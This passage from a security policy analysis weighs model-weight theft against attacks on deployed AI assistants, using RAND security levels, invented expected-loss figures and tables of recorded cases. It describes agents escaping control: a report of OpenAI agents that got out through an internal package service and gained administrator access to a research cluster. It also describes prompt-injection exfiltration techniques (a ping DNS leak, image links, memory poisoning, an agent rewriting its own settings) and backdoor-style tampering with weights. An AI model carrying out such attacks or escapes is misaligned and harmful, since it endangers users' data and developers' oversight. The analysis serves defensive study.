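The argument fails for a model that is well ahead of the open ones, and the published figures probably understate how far ahead a stolen model could be, because they compare only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic obtained its encryption results with unreleased versions of Claude. If a developer finished training a model four months before releasing it, a thief who took it immediately would have a lead four months longer than the published one.

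A few months can also matter a great deal. Rescorla notes that Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, which found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. This let Mozilla look for flaws before attackers had the same tool. A thief with a copy of Mythos could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, and would have needed only one that Mozilla had not yet fixed.

The argument also depends on companies continuing to release strong open models. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says Chinese companies tend to do so "for now, at least". If they stopped, the best closed models would move further ahead of the open ones, and stealing a closed model's weights would become more valuable.

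Hardware limits who could use a stolen frontier model. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Users ran a version of LLaMA on a laptop, but few people who downloaded a model the size of Kimi K3 could run it on their own equipment. A public leak would therefore help ordinary criminals less than the number of downloads suggested, though a state or a well-funded group could buy or rent the chips.

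### Which failure to guard against first

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues for preparing for a rare but enormous loss. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop protection against the most capable states. Nevo argues that companies will not invest enough on their own because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Competition makes this worse, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

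Preparation also takes time. Nevo writes that if national security depended on SL5 protection tomorrow, the United States would still be years from having it. A government that waited for the first disastrous theft would start much too late. Nevo therefore wants the tools ready even if developers don't use all of them right away.

Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Ro Khanna, the congressman who wrote to five AI companies in September 2026, warned that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity. He also warned that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI. Neither has happened, so his case rests on what a stolen model could do.

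The claim about China depends partly on chips. In comments leaked in July 2026 and quoted by Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. A company in that position could use stolen weights instead of training its own model. It would still need chips to run the model for many users or to train a successor, so one theft might erase the lead in models without giving China an equal AI industry.

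One argument for putting deployed systems first is that harm involving them has already happened. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 47 records of realised harm in which an attacker was involved and a generative AI system acted. Rescorla writes in a general guide for policymakers that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection, and that it may be impossible with current language models. Companies are nevertheless connecting these models to email, files and payment systems. Defenders can also learn fairly quickly whether their work on deployed systems is helping, because attackers and researchers test those systems all the time.

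But the Drift thefts show that not all losses through AI products result from manipulating a model. A company trying to prevent the losses already occurring might gain more from storing passwords more securely than from making its model resist planted instructions.

People who put weights first can reply that most application losses are small enough for a business to survive, and that vendors have customers who will demand repairs. This is only partly convincing, because Nevo's point that companies bear only a fraction of the harm also applies to applications. If an assistant leaks a customer's files, the vendor does not bear all the resulting harm. Vendors can also dismiss a problem at first, as Slack did when it rejected the report of its flaw.

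People who put deployed systems first can reply that dangerous capabilities will spread even if nobody steals any weights. In a statement of 2 December 2026, three US agencies said they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get the capabilities of today's frontier models, and that they want industry and government to upgrade their defences faster (reported in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). Those upgrades would help whether the capabilities spread through theft, distillation or open release.

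That is a good reason to upgrade defences, but it doesn't justify neglecting the weights, because keeping them secure may give defenders time to upgrade. The delay helps only if defenders use it. The two priorities therefore conflict less than they seem to, though they still compete for a developer's security staff and for public money.

### An expected-loss calculation

The disagreement can be put in numbers by multiplying how often each failure happens by what it costs. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that attackers breach 40 AI applications a year and that each breach costs $2 million. The expected loss is

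40 × $2 million = $80 million a year.

Suppose also that the theft of a frontier model's weights would cost $10 billion. If *p* is the probability of such a theft in a given year, the two expected losses are equal when

*p* × $10 billion = $80 million, so *p* = 0.8%.

The expected loss from weight theft exceeds that from application breaches only if the annual probability of a theft is above 0.8%, or about one theft in 125 years. This threshold is inversely proportional to the assumed cost of a theft.

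| Assumed cost of one weight theft | Yearly probability at which the expected losses are equal |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8% |
| $10 billion | 0.8% |
| $100 billion | 0.08% |
| $1 trillion | 0.008% |

Two people who agree completely about application breaches can therefore disagree about which failure does more harm. If both think the yearly probability of weight theft is 1%, the one who expects a theft to cost $1 billion gets an expected loss of $10 million a year and ranks application breaches as more harmful. The other, who expects a theft to cost $100 billion, gets an expected loss of $1 billion a year and ranks weight theft as more harmful.

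The application figures are uncertain too. Doubling the number of breaches would raise the threshold for a $10 billion theft only to 1.6%, but applications can also suffer a rare and very large loss. If attackers used a single flaw in a widely used assistant against 5,000 customers, at a loss of $2 million each, the total would be $10 billion, as much as the weight theft in the example.

A larger expected loss does not justify every protection against it. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose the extra security cost $20 billion over ten years, or $2 billion a year, and removed the risk completely. At a yearly theft probability of 0.8%, it would pay for itself only if a theft did at least $250 billion of harm. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities, which would cost much less and might improve these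 estimates.

Past cases are not enough to estimate the probability of theft. Even if every theft became public, the 20 developer-years without one in the earlier illustration would be consistent with up to 0.15 thefts per developer per year. For five developers, that is up to 0.75 thefts a year, or $7.5 billion in expected annual losses at $10 billion per theft. The record is therefore consistent with any expected loss from zero to $7.5 billion a year, a range that includes the $80 million from applications. The five developers would have to go 375 years without a theft to lower their combined bound to 0.8% a year, the rate at which expected losses from theft would equal those from applications.

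We can't estimate the cost of a theft from the known leaks either. Nobody has estimated the harm from LLaMA or Miqu in dollars, and neither model was far ahead of what people could soon download lawfully. Even a long list of thefts could be misleading if a few of them did most of the damage. Suppose that 99 thefts in 100 cost $100 million each and the other costs $1 trillion. The average is then about $10 billion, almost all of it from the one disaster. Someone who had seen 50 such thefts would have a 61% chance of having missed the disaster, in which case they would conclude that a theft costs $100 million.

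## Testing which protections would have stopped the recorded cases

Six cases left enough evidence to examine which protection would have stopped them. They are the leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's image model, and the attacks on Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) and Cline. NovelAI's is the only confirmed leak that reportedly followed an intrusion, and Cline is the only application case with a confirmed loss.

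Strict protection of stored weights would probably have stopped the NovelAI leak. Meta and Mistral gave out their files on purpose, so it could have stopped those two leaks only by forbidding them to do so. Tighter permissions would have stopped the attack on Cline, while Slack AI and Copilot needed firmer control over where an answer could send data. These are judgements, since nobody has rerun the attacks with the protections in place.

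### Five protections for weights

RAND lists measures for each of its security levels. Most of the measures relevant to the three leaks first appear at SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL2 a developer stores them only on servers, not laptops. At SL3 it keeps them in a few central places, and researchers can't make another copy for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, which has to stay inside the developer's access-control system.

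Access control determines who can use the weights and how. SL2 requires a physical security key at login. At SL3, even an authorised researcher can't read the file directly. One option is an interface that runs the model and returns only its results. Before anyone uses it, the security team checks that it couldn't be used to rebuild the weights. A function that returned one weight at a time would fail that check, because a program could call it repeatedly until it had them all. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

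Limits on outbound data slow theft because the weights file is so large. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any program on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends back at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. In another example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy a terabyte.

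A thief could steal less data, because a copy with only four bits per weight still works fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the time needed falls to about 21 years. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts in RAND's example would need only five months. The monthly quota therefore protects much better against one insider than against an intruder who has taken over many accounts. It is also looser than the limit RAND suggests elsewhere of 1% of the weights a year for all users combined.

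Hardware protection, which starts at SL4, mainly means confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips were not ready for routine use and did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

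At SL3, all employees undergo background checks, and those with access to the weights also undergo extensive screening every six months. Employees also learn what to report about colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

| Protection | LLaMA | Miqu | NovelAI |
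|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Would have prevented the leak, but only by cancelling the handout to researchers | Would have prevented it, but only by refusing the customer a file | Might have limited the risk, though the intruders needed only one copy |
| Access control | Stricter vetting would have reduced the number of recipients; an interface instead of a download would have prevented the leak | An interface on Mistral's own servers would have prevented it | Probably would have prevented it, depending on how the intruders got in |
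| Limits on outbound data | Nothing, because Meta intended the files to leave | Nothing at Mistral; at the customer, a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would have stretched the copying to about ten years | Probably would have prevented it, whatever the way in |
| Hardware protection | Would have prevented it in principle, but at the expense of research that needs the weights themselves | Would have prevented it in principle, but the technology was not ready | Would have made a stolen file useless without its key, but the technology was not ready |
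| Insider screening | Nothing, if the leaker was an outside recipient | Nothing at Mistral, because the leaker worked for a customer | Nothing, if the intruders were outsiders |

The ten years for Miqu assume a file of 35 gigabytes, its size at four bits per weight.

### Would strong weight security have prevented the known leaks?

A developer that strictly followed SL3 would not have lost LLaMA or Miqu the way Meta and Mistral did, because every full copy has to stay inside the developer's access-control system. But SL3 would have prevented these leaks simply by ruling out the decision to share the files. Neither company is known to have had weak security on its own servers. Each decided that giving trusted outsiders a copy was worth the risk, and better server security would not have changed that decision.

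Keeping the files would also have limited what recipients could do with the models. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it satisfies none of the SL3 options. Meta had released LLaMA for research, and some of that research would have been impossible through a restricted interface. Mistral's customer might have lost less than the researchers by using the model on Mistral's servers, but neither company has explained why the customer needed a file.

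It would be unfair to blame RAND for this gap. Its study covers how AI companies can protect the weights they consider critical, and leaves them to decide which weights those are. RAND also describes its levels as a rough guide, not a standard that companies must meet. One of the five settings it lists as needing protection is a model that another organisation runs on its own machines, and Miqu seems to have leaked from such a setting. But most of the measures assume that the developer controls the computers, and confidential computing, the measure best suited to a customer's machines, was the least mature.

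RAND nevertheless cites the LLaMA and Miqu leaks in its introduction as evidence that capable models can be leaked irreversibly. The leaks are much weaker evidence that the rest of the programme, such as guards, sealed hardware and isolated networks, would have prevented them.

The NovelAI leak fits the programme better. SL3's limit on outbound data would probably have helped even though we don't know how the intruder got in. But SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which is a lot for Anlatan, a small company selling stories and pictures. It could more realistically have adopted SL2, with its hardware keys, encrypted storage and outside testing. Whether SL2 would have been enough depends on the details of the break-in. Only one of the three cases therefore supports the claim that strong weight security prevents leaks, and it does so weakly.

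### Four protections for applications

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its current task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change. Software must work out the new permissions from an ordinary English sentence, when the agent's context already contains text written by strangers. Phone apps avoid most of this difficulty because their developers know in advance what each app will do.

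Developers mostly rely on training to make a model separate trusted from untrusted content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper from largely the same group, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. It proposes that ordinary software outside the model should also check every action, as an operating system does with an untrusted program.

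One such check, called information-flow control, tracks where information came from. The software labels each piece of text, for example as "private" or "from a stranger". A model mixes everything it reads, so its answer has to carry all the labels of its input. A fixed rule can then refuse to send anything labelled "private" to an outside address, whatever an attacker has tricked the model into writing. But after a long task almost everything carries every label, and the rule starts to block legitimate work. Developers can allow exceptions, but nobody has a generally reliable way to decide when one is safe.

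Blocking automatic links and images closes the route that EchoLeak used to send data out. The application refuses to load any outside address that the model has written. A list of approved sites is weaker, because an approved site may pass the request on, as Microsoft Teams did. Agents that run commands can also send data out in other ways. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys and run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. The command first looks up the other computer's name. The agent had put the keys in that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker.

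Human approval means the application asks the user before doing something risky. Claude Code already asked before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it mistakenly let `ping` run without asking. An attack on Cursor, another programming tool, worked only if the developer had turned approval off. People turn it off because frequent questions are tiresome, and those who leave it on may not know enough to answer them well.

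| Protection | Slack AI | EchoLeak | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limited help: searching only the channels the user had joined would have excluded this post, but not one in a shared channel | Limited help: with fewer documents in its context, Copilot would have had less to leak | Would have prevented the attack, because sorting bug reports did not require running commands |
| Separating trusted from untrusted content | Would have prevented it if the separation held | Would have prevented it if the separation held, but Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not | Would have prevented it if the separation held |
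| Blocking automatic links and images | Nothing if it covered only images; a block on outside links would have prevented the leak | Would have prevented it, but only if no approved site could forward the request | Nothing, because the attack used a command and not a link or image in an answer |
| Human approval | Little help, because the user clicked the link willingly | Would have prevented it if Copilot had asked before contacting an outside server and the user had refused | Would have prevented it if a maintainer had checked each command, but the agent's purpose was to work unattended |

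Cline's case was the easiest to remedy, because its maintainers could have removed the agent's permission to run commands without making it worse at its job. Slack AI and Copilot had no permission that was so clearly unnecessary. In the Slack demonstration, the assistant needed to read the key because the developer had asked for it. The fault was that text from a stranger could control where the key went next, and a rule based on labels would have addressed that directly.

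### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also found that all 11 agent attacks it studied broke secure information flow. The researchers chose published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Cursor and the programming agent Devin. They compared each attack with five long-established principles of computer security, recorded which ones the product had violated, and suggested a defence. Christodorescu and colleagues had already published the same 11 cases in December 2025.

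The paper marks the violations in a summary table and discusses them case by case. The table and the discussion differ on three of the attacks, so it is worth counting the violations in each.

| Principle | What it requires | Violations in the summary | Violations in the case descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data must not reach places that should not have it | 11 | 11 |
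| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions it needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | A trusted component checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the parts that enforce security | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects users and administrators to make mistakes | 2 | 1 |

The result for information flow is the same either way, but the paper applies this principle broadly. It defines the principle in terms of sensitive data getting out, yet also counts cases where bad instructions got in. One of Devin's violations, for example, is that it accepted instructions from an unknown source. On this reading, every successful indirect prompt injection violates the principle by definition. The score of 11 out of 11 therefore reflects the kind of attacks these were more than how many of them a particular defence would stop.

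The selection is also narrow. Ten of the 11 attacks, which the paper calls representative, come from Embrace the Red, the blog of Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the 2025 version. Many of the harmless records in Kumar and colleagues' registry come from the same blog. A sample of criminals' attacks might look quite different, since the thieves in the Drift case simply stole access tokens.

The researchers did not rebuild any of the products with their defences and attack them again, so their conclusion that the three main mechanisms they propose would eliminate a large share of attacks is plausible but untested. For a 2024 attack that hid stolen Copilot data in invisible characters, they recommend cleaning the model's output and asking a person for approval before the model reads sensitive data. They say this gives only incomplete protection because nobody can list every safe web address.

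Existing agents often lack such protections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that none of the four agents tested withstood every attack. All four let an attacker extract data from other users' sessions and send messages without permission, although their designs relied on the assumption that an agent would reply only to the people who wrote to it. An agent called IronClaw did best, with only seven attacks succeeding against it. The researchers attribute this partly to its smaller set of features, which made some of the attacks impossible. Having fewer features also limits what customers can do with the agent.

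The same experiments are a reason not to rely on the model to stop attacks. The tested models carried out most of the attacks without refusing, although some attacks needed rewording, and one failed against GPT-5.5 within the researchers' budget.

### Does weight security do nothing for assistants?

A limit on outbound data does almost nothing to protect a customer's data. The limit in RAND's example would not have helped Slack or Microsoft, because an attacker restricted to 400 kilobytes an hour could still take 8,000 API keys of 50 characters each in that time. The limit works for weights because they fill a huge file that is of little use in small pieces, whereas a single line of text can be the most valuable thing in a mailbox.

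The claim is wrong about the developer's own systems, because RAND's levels also cover the accounts, software and networks around the weights. SL1 requires least privilege for employees, and SL3 requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. If Cline's maintainers had applied least privilege to their agent, it could not have reached credentials that allowed publishing. Requiring a second person to approve releases might also have stopped the unauthorised version, but only if the service distributing it enforced the approval, because an intruder with a valid publishing token can skip any check that exists only inside the project.

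OpenAI's runaway agents are a stronger example, although they don't count as an application case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces their escape to the internal service they had used to pass messages. The service was for fetching software packages, and it would make outside requests for agents that had no direct internet connection. The agents eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, the kind of system where a developer may well keep weights. A limit on how much data can leave the weight servers applies to agents as well as to human thieves. Restricting what internal services can contact would have made this escape harder too.

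The paper argues that OpenAI's controls were incomplete, so their failure does not show, as some people conclude, that a capable enough agent will escape any controls. That is fair, but nobody has yet shown that complete controls are practical, and the paper acknowledges that they are difficult to build around large, general-purpose services. At SL4, RAND keeps the connection to the weights as small as possible by passing all traffic through specialised hardware that can do only a few simple things and can't run other programs. The paper likewise recommends that the trusted parts of an agent system be small and built for one purpose, so that engineers can check them thoroughly. Developers could use much of the same work to protect their weights and to confine their agents.

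### Protection against tampering

A model can be kept secret and still be unsafe to use. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not have it, from integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to it. An intruder who altered a model's weights could, for example, make it write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appeared. A limit on outbound data would not help, because the intruder would not need to take anything out. The developer might go on selling the altered model.

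RAND says that it leaves integrity out. It also excludes the poisoning of training data, in which an attacker plants examples for a model to learn from. Some of its measures protect integrity anyway. At SL3, a developer keeps a read-only reference copy of the software that guards the weights and frequently compares it with the running software. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, so that several people have time to notice and block it. RAND notes that developers could extend the reference copy to the rest of the system.

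The criticism is therefore right about the weights but only partly right about the software around them. A developer could close some of the remaining gap with little effort by recording a hash of the finished weights and checking it each time a server loads them. This check would detect later changes to the file, but not a flaw the model learned from poisoned data.

None of the confirmed weight leaks involved tampering, but some of the recorded application cases did. Cline's users received a version that its maintainers had not approved. In one of the 11 agent attacks, a planted instruction made Amp, a programming agent, change its own settings file so that it would run the attacker's commands.

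Tampering can also be the first step of a theft. Another of the 11 attacks planted an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible picture. RAND recognises the same danger for weights. If a developer relies on a model to spot suspicious requests or network traffic, an attacker who can manipulate that model may get past it and reach the weights.
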